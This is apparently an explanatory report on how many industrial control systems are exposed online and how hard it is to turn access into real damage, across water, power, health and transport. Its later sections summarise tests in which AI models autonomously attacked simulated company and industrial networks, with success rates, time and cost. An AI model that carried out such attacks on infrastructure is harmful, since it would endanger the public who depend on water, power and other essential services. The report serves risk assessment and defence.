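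### Why the counts are wrong in both directions

Some of the devices are honeypots, decoy computers that security researchers set up to imitate controllers so that they can attract attackers and study their methods. Mladenov and colleagues looked for known signs of decoy software, such as a default serial number that no real device has. They also suspected machines in commercial data centres, where a pump controller would not normally be, and machines with more than 30 open channels. About 15% of the machines they found in April 2024 were suspected decoys, rising to 25% by January 2025, and the share was 92% for one factory protocol.

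Censys (2026) removed some machines from its count in August after deciding they were probably not real control devices. A count that doesn't exclude such machines will be too high.

Changing addresses can also inflate a count. If a pump's modem gets a new address every week, a month's list of addresses will include the pump four times. Umbelino counts addresses by the month, which probably explains part of the gap between his figure and Censys'. Only 68% of the apparently real devices that Mladenov and colleagues found in January 2024 were still at the same address in April, and most of the others had probably moved to new ones.

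Other devices never appear in a scan, because a company's firewall may block the scanner or hundreds of customers may share one public address. Mladenov and colleagues think address sharing explains why only about 2.5% of the apparently real devices they found were in China. Their data also largely left out IPv6 addresses, the internet's newer numbering system. Rodda and Mavroudis add that Shodan has trouble identifying devices that use unusual channels or return little identifying information.

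About 70% of the machines in Censys' count are on consumer and mobile networks, where a machine's IP address often identifies only a phone or internet company, making it hard to warn the owner. Mladenov and colleagues told a Dutch internet provider about 246 exposed devices, and it replied that it would consider informing its customers. They also wrote to four industrial plants in Germany. After 90 days, none had answered and the devices were still online. A large energy company in northern Europe confirmed that it had exposed a device by accident.

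An attacker who wants to cut off a particular city's water has the same difficulty finding the right device, but one who will accept any target does not. Shodan users cannot search for industrial devices by known flaw, so they have to compare each device's model and software version with published lists of flaws. An AI agent could do this tedious work for tens of thousands of devices.

### What the exposed devices are for

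The protocol a device uses gives a clue to its purpose. Mladenov and colleagues found 7,673 apparently real devices using a protocol designed for power grids, and 5,409 gauges that measure the contents of tanks, mostly fuel tanks. About 32,000 devices used one of two protocols common in building automation, which covers systems such as heating, lighting and lifts. The largest group, 49,040, used Modbus, which so many industries use that it reveals little about a device's owner.

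Hackread's *US and Europe Account for 73% of Global Exposed ICS Systems* reports that over half of the exposed US devices in Censys' 2024 data were related to building controls. Many exposed devices are therefore not critical to anyone outside the building. Losing the heating in an office is a nuisance, though losing the ventilation in a hospital could be serious.

### What auditors have found

An audit starts with a list of organisations, so it can give a percentage of a known total. The clearest example is *Cybersecurity Concerns Related to Drinking Water Systems* (2024), from the US Environmental Protection Agency's watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. Its scan covered 1,062 water systems that each serve at least 50,000 people and together serve about 193 million.

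| Result of the scan on 8 October 2024 | Water systems | Share of systems | People served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high-risk weakness | 97 | 9% | 26.6 million |
| Medium or low-risk weakness | 211 | 20% | 82.7 million |

The scan examined more than 75,000 addresses from outside without trying to break in, so it did not show that an outsider could control the water in the 97 systems that make up the 9%. Its scoring covered email security and general computer maintenance as well as software flaws, so a serious weakness might be in a billing office. The scan could also have missed a modem that the water company had forgotten about.

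Cybersecurity Dive notes that the 1,062 water systems are only a fraction of the tens of thousands in the country. Smaller systems often have no security specialist. In separate inspections, the EPA found that more than 70% of the systems it visited broke a legal requirement to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. Some had never changed their default passwords.

In July 2026, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers most often got in through controllers connected directly to mobile modems. Some of the attacks disrupted water supplies.

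Official findings for other sectors are less direct. In 2021, GAO, the US government's auditor, warned that local power networks were becoming more vulnerable, partly because companies could increasingly operate them remotely, and that the potential harm from an attack was poorly understood. In 2024, GAO reported that the Federal Aviation Administration had rated 51 of its 138 air traffic control systems as unsustainable. That rating reflects problems such as age and a shortage of spare parts, and old systems may be harder to reach over a network than new ones. In December 2024, the White House said that Chinese hackers had broken into at least nine American telecoms companies.

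Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that tests of 58 critical government computer systems had found significant gaps in their defences, and that the government did not know how vulnerable at least 228 of its older systems were. In March 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, judged electricity, telecoms and banking the best-prepared sectors, and found health, gas and shipping less prepared than their importance warranted. Neither review measured how much equipment an outsider could reach.

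### Reaching equipment indirectly

A controller that no scan can find may still be connected to the internet through a few layers of other computers. Rodda and Mavroudis describe a common design in which controllers operate the pumps, control-room computers supervise the controllers, and engineers use their own computers to change the controllers' programs. The office network is the layer above these, with email and an internet connection.

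An intruder could get into a power company's office network by tricking a clerk into opening a fake invoice, then find an engineer's computer connected to both the office and control networks and use it to send commands to a controller. Firewalls between the two networks should prevent this. But many companies rely on those firewalls because the equipment behind them is hard to update, so an intruder who gets past them may face few other defenses. A capable AI could search the office network for a way through more persistently than most people would.

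Remote maintenance gives attackers a shorter route to equipment. A technician may install a mobile modem to adjust a distant pump without driving to it. In its July warning, CISA (2026) noted that even companies with otherwise good security may have no record of such modems and may leave them out of their security scans.

One installer often serves many sites. If it sets up 20 pumping stations with the same modem and password, an attacker who gets into one can get into the rest. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports similar network set-ups among several victims of the summer attacks. A flaw in shared software can also affect many brands of controller at once. More than 500 hardware makers use the program CODESYS to run their controllers, according to Umbelino.

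An attack on a supplier can also disrupt organisations whose own computers are secure. Change Healthcare processes bills and prescriptions for much of the American health system. In February 2024, criminals entered its network through a remote access page that required only a password. The company shut down its systems to contain the attack. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported an effect on patient care, such as delays in approving treatment.

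Internet scans are likely to miss equipment that is controlled through cloud services. Suppose 300 small water companies operate their pumps through one supplier's website. The pump controllers connect to the supplier and accept no connections from anyone else, so a scan would not count them as exposed. But someone who took over the supplier's main account could send commands to the pumps at all 300 companies.

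Software updates pass through many of these barriers because companies want them. In 2020, Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. American officials later said the hackers went on to break into nine government agencies and about 100 companies, a small fraction of those they could have reached.

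### The CrowdStrike update

A mistake on 19 July 2024 showed how far one update can spread. CrowdStrike, which sells a program that watches computers for intruders, sent a new file of detection rules to customers' Windows computers. The rules required 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched and crashed. The program runs in the core of Windows, so Windows crashed too, and on many machines it crashed again after every restart.

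CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million computers. Withdrawing it did not repair them, so staff often had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and some American emergency call centres had trouble handling calls.

The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of those running Windows. The disruption was large because many of CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, hospitals and other organisations that provide essential services. Some customers had set the program to delay new versions in case of faults, but this setting did not apply to files of detection rules.

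To reach the same computers, an attacker would have to break into CrowdStrike and pass off a malicious file as genuine. That is much harder than finding an exposed pump, but success would give access to far more machines. The attacker would still not have direct access to most industrial controllers, which do not run Windows, although the control-room computers that supervise them often do.

### The outages of November 2026

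In November 2026, faults disrupted services at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the FAA and the National Security Agency within about a week. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals or other attackers had caused them.

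The FAA's failure was the most visible. On 13 November, the agency stopped flights from taking off across the country for about five hours (CBS News, *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026). CBS's sources blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a router that failed during routine maintenance (Boggs, *What caused the FAA ground stop?*, 2026), and the FAA described a flood of data from two sites (Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). All three explanations could be parts of the same failure. The FAA ruled out its new AI system, SMART, as the cause (Ryan, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026).

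The outages show that a fault in one network can stop a service across a whole country, but they are not evidence that an AI attacked anything. Even without attacking, AI may make such faults more common, because companies are hurrying to patch the flaws that AI tools find.

### The best figures by sector

| Sector | Measure | Figure | Date | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Large American systems with a critical or high-risk weakness | 97 of 1,062 | October 2024 | Whether an intruder could reach the pumps, or how safe smaller systems are |
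| Power | Exposed devices worldwide that use a power-grid protocol | 7,673 | April 2024 | How much electricity they control |
| Fuel | Exposed tank gauges worldwide | 5,409 | April 2024 | Whether an intruder could stop fuel supplies |
| Buildings | Exposed devices worldwide that use two common building protocols | About 32,000 | April 2024 | How many are in hospitals or other critical buildings |
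| Health | American hospitals reporting that the Change Healthcare attack affected patient care | 74% of nearly 1,000 | March 2024 | Whether an intruder could reach the hospitals' own equipment |
| Transport | American air traffic control systems that the FAA rated unsustainable | 51 of 138 | 2023 | Whether an outsider could reach them |
| Telecoms | American companies that Chinese hackers broke into | At least nine | December 2024 | How much of each network the hackers could control |
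| All sectors | Exposed industrial control machines worldwide | About 134,000 | Early 2026 | What share of all such machines this is, or how many others an intruder could reach indirectly |

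## Does reaching a system mean being able to do damage with it?

Sometimes an attacker only needs to connect to a system to do damage with it. On the night of 1 November 2026, hackers changed the temperature settings of cooling systems at at least 17 Dutch businesses, including butchers, small shops and a frozen-food warehouse. The systems had weak security and still used default passwords, according to Engineers Online's *Hackers manipuleren industriële koelsystemen* (2026). Power stations and waterworks are usually harder to damage, because an intruder who connects to one still faces several obstacles.

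### Between the connection and the damage

Suppose an intruder connects to the controller of a pump that fills a town's water tower and wants to make the tower overflow. She first needs the controller to accept her commands. Some controllers accept commands from anyone who can connect, but others require a password or let outsiders read the water level but not change anything.

She also needs to know this particular plant, because its controller may store hundreds of unlabelled numbers. One sets the level at which the pump stops, and another only sets how often the controller saves its records. If she changes the wrong one, nothing may happen, or the pump may stop and a technician may come to look.

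If she finds the right number and raises it, the water rises until a float switch cuts the pump's power. The switch is separate from the controller and contains no software, so no message can change it. If the switch is broken, somebody will eventually notice water in the street, and an operator can turn the pump off by hand. Large plants also have safety controllers, which are separate computers that shut equipment down when the pressure or temperature passes a limit. Because these run software, an intruder who reaches them may be able to disable them.

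Where these protections are missing, commands alone can wreck a machine. In a 2007 experiment called Aurora, the Idaho National Laboratory destroyed a large diesel generator by remote control. But the researchers knew exactly how the generator worked, and nobody was trying to stop them.

### What real attacks achieved

The table compares six well-documented attacks.

| Attack | Effect | Duration | Attackers' effort |
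|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | About 1,000 uranium centrifuges probably broke | Months | Years of work, probably by two governments |
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours | At least six months inside the networks |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | About an hour | Months of preparation and purpose-built software |
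| Saudi petrochemical plant, 2017 | Safety controllers shut down equipment twice | Until staff restarted it | Reportedly about three years inside the network |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | The company stopped its fuel pipeline | About five days, with some shortages for longer | One stolen password and about a week |
| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with grid operators, and a steam turbine stopped | A short outage at the turbine; the farms kept generating | Months of preparation at one plant |

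Stuxnet required the most knowledge of its target. The program changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant while showing the operators normal readings. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which reportedly tested it on similar centrifuges first. It spread to many thousands of other computers, but its makers had written it for the equipment at Natanz, and it is not known to have damaged machinery anywhere else.

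In Ukraine in 2015, the attackers cut the power from the electricity companies' own control rooms and disabled computers that staff needed to restore it. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand. Manual switching also ended the 2016 outage. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the security company Dragos, later argued that the 2016 attackers had meant to disable protective equipment so that restoring the power would cause lasting damage, but that they had made mistakes.

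The Saudi attack is the most worrying of the six because the intruders reached the safety controllers, which are meant to prevent explosions and toxic gas leaks. Their tampering caused a fault, and the controllers shut equipment down, as designed. The second shutdown led investigators to the intruders. An attacker who needs to experiment on a working plant may therefore be discovered before the attack is ready.

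Colonial's attackers caused the widest disruption in the table with the least effort, and there is no evidence that they reached the pipeline's controls. They locked the company's business computers and demanded a ransom. Colonial itself shut down the pipeline, partly because it feared the attack might spread. The pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the East Coast, and panic buying made the shortages worse. A company that can't tell how far an intruder has got may shut down its own systems as a precaution.

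### Thirty wind and solar farms

The Polish attack shows most clearly that access to a system need not lead to serious damage. According to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, the attackers disabled equipment that let grid operators monitor and control the farms remotely. They had enough access to threaten generation as well, but the farms kept producing power. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable.

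The attack on the farms seems to have been at least partly automated. Within each part of a network, it went through the devices in address order and stopped at the first failure. Some control-room computers weren't damaged because the attackers didn't know their passwords. An AI agent would probably have kept going after a failure, so better automation could have done more damage without any deeper knowledge of wind farms.

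On the same day, the attackers tried to erase the data on computers at a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers, but security software on the computers blocked the attempt. Suspicious activity at the plant had begun in March, nine months earlier, though CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was behind all of it.

In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* revealed that a second, smaller plant had fared worse, with attackers stopping its steam turbine and water treatment system. The operators responded quickly, and the 50,000 residents who depend on the plant kept their heating. CERT Polska linked the campaign to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies Dragos and ESET pointed to a group in Russian military intelligence, according to Rescana's *CERT Polska Report*.

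### Intruders who wait

Some attackers gain access to systems years before they might use it to do damage. In May 2023, Microsoft exposed a group of Chinese state hackers that it named Volt Typhoon. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had broken into the computers of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The targets had little value for ordinary spying, so the agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

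Volt Typhoon is not known to have cut off any service. The agencies mostly described access to office computers, so the group might still have needed to reach the controls and learn how each plant worked. But an attack that takes a year to prepare can begin within minutes of an order once the preparation is done. The long wait also gives defenders time to find the intruders, as they did in the cases that became public.

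### Could household devices black out a grid?

An attacker might avoid the power company's computers and take over its customers' appliances instead. A grid has to generate as much electricity as people use at every moment. If demand suddenly rises, generators slow down, power flows change, and some lines may carry more than they safely can.

Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker who switches on many internet-connected air conditioners or heaters at once. In their model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand overloaded some lines. These switched off and their load shifted to other lines, until 263 lines had failed and 86% of demand was unmet. They estimated that the attacker would need about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to 1.5% of Polish households having one each.

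At one kilowatt each, those air conditioners use 210 megawatts, less than the output of one large power station. Grids regularly survive the sudden loss of a large power station, which is a reason to doubt that such a small change in demand would black out most of a country.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*. They simulated a North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points and modelled its protective equipment in more detail, including equipment that automatically cuts off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Some simulated attacks split the grid into separate parts or left some customers without power, but the grid withstood a wide range of attacks without a complete blackout.

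Both teams assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances and could switch them all at the same time. They differed mainly in how they treated the grid's defences. Huang and colleagues' version is closer to how operators run real grids, but it depends on the protective equipment working as intended.

In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022) later simulated a cleverer attacker, who knows the state of the grid and switches on appliances only when and where this would do the most harm. They found that such attacks could succeed where cruder ones fail. But the attacker needs detailed knowledge of one particular grid, much as Stuxnet's makers needed knowledge of one plant. A capable AI could calculate when and where to switch on the appliances, but it would still need data about that grid.

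Solar panels may be a better target than air conditioners. The security company Forescout estimated in 2025 that an attacker who controlled 4.5 gigawatts of solar power, less than 2% of Europe's total, could lower the grid's frequency enough for operators to start cutting off some customers to protect the rest.

Protective equipment can also make a grid fault worse. On 28 April 2025, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high, protective equipment disconnected power stations, and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Operators had restored most of the supply by the next morning. The evidence as a whole makes a power cut of some hours plausible if an attacker controls enough devices, but it gives little reason to expect one that lasts for weeks.

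### AI models in simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated networks without human help. One of these networks, The Last Ones, represents a small company. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, includes an industrial control system. A third, Zero Energy, is newer and better defended, and simulates a research company's office computers, with no industrial equipment.

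| Model | Result published | Simulated network | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Cooling Tower | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
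| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The April failure on Cooling Tower is weak evidence about the model's ability to attack industrial equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The newer version succeeded in three of ten attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that these were the first successes by any model. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

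The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in some ways. The models started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The Last Ones also contained a route that AISI had deliberately left open.

Zero Energy had no such route. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two newest models found ways in that nobody had planned. They were told only to take control of the computers in the company's research department. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest attack took just over five hours and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that both models did original security research and built their own tools,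 which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks.

A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, and the computers lacked the latest security updates. Automatic security software was running, but no security team was watching. The test therefore can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed for 15 hours in a real company, or what damage they could have done afterwards.

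Other tests suggest that staying hidden is still difficult. Some of the AI systems in *AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) got past the defences on individual computers, but they left warning signs, and their results varied widely between runs. However, those systems were older than the Astra models. AISI also regards its Zero Energy results as a minimum, since a larger budget or better set-up might have improved them.

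A supplier's safeguards can't restrain a model that anyone can download and alter. Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model released in July, completed a 32-step company network test in one of ten attempts, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The best closed models completed it in six or seven.

### AI models and industrial equipment

*AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October on tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated laboratory. AI models met every objective in eight industrial scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, a model that started at the edge of the network reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. The models had not seen these systems before, and they tried something else when one approach failed. This weakens the idea that only a few specialists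 can find their way around a plant's systems. But moving equipment is easier than breaking it, and Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the results because it sells protection against such attacks.

Frenos, another company that sells industrial security, tested only whether models could plan an attack. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports the results of 2,520 attempts to produce a complete plan. Three of the models that Frenos counted among the most advanced succeeded about 90% of the time, while three others in that group succeeded 18–32% of the time. The best downloadable model from outside the United States succeeded 36% of the time, and the best American downloadable model 5%. Frenos didn't name the models, and none of them carried out its plan,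 so the figures don't account for unexpected problems at a real plant.

To help defenders, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant, according to Anthropic. Claude took far less time than a human expert would have needed, so a water company could test its defences more often.

### Will sabotage stay rare?

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer (2021) argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* that hackers struggle to act quickly, cause great damage and stay in control at once. An attacker who rushes makes mistakes, and one who wants a large effect needs more time, during which she may be discovered. In an extreme case, Russian military hackers lost control of NotPetya, a destructive program they released in Ukraine in 2017. It spread to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and the White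 House put the damage at $10 billion.

The table of attacks mostly supports Maschmeyer. Except in the Colonial attack, the attackers spent months or years on operations whose damage was usually small or brief. But they spent much of that time on work that needed scarce experts, such as finding a way through office networks and studying unfamiliar equipment. AI models now do some of this work in hours. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that agents can write and run programs that attackers once had to write themselves. RAND also saw one model use the progress another model had made against the same target. An agent might similarly take over access that an earlier intruder had left behind.

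More labour helps most when the attacker will accept any victim. Suppose an AI has only a 5% chance of disrupting any one waterworks. If it tries 100 of them and the attempts are independent, it will disrupt five on average, and the chance of at least one success is over 99%. But an attacker who wants to black out a region may have to disable five particular sites at once. Even with a 50% chance at each, the chance of disabling all five is only about 3%.

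Extra copies of an AI can't get round a float switch, and an AI that needs to experiment on a real plant runs the same risk of discovery as the intruders in Saudi Arabia. It could practise on a replica or an accurate simulation of the equipment, but somebody would have to build one. Causing lasting or deadly physical damage is therefore likely to remain much harder than causing a short interruption, even if AI makes break-ins easy.

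Real attacks have begun to change, mostly in number. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of security fixes. It also said that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords.

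Between September and 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses. That month, NCSC's *Cyber chief* warned that AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure could come within two years. Familiar weaknesses may be enough for such attacks, since default passwords helped attackers get into both the Dutch cooling systems and the Polish wind farms.

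Many small attacks would also strain the last defence, manual control. Suppose a water company has 100 pumping stations and five repair crews, and each crew needs an hour to drive to a station and start its pump by hand. The company could restore one station in about an hour, but restoring all 100 would take 20 hours. The last town to be reconnected would still have water if its tower held a day's supply, but would go without for 12 hours if the tower held only eight hours' worth.
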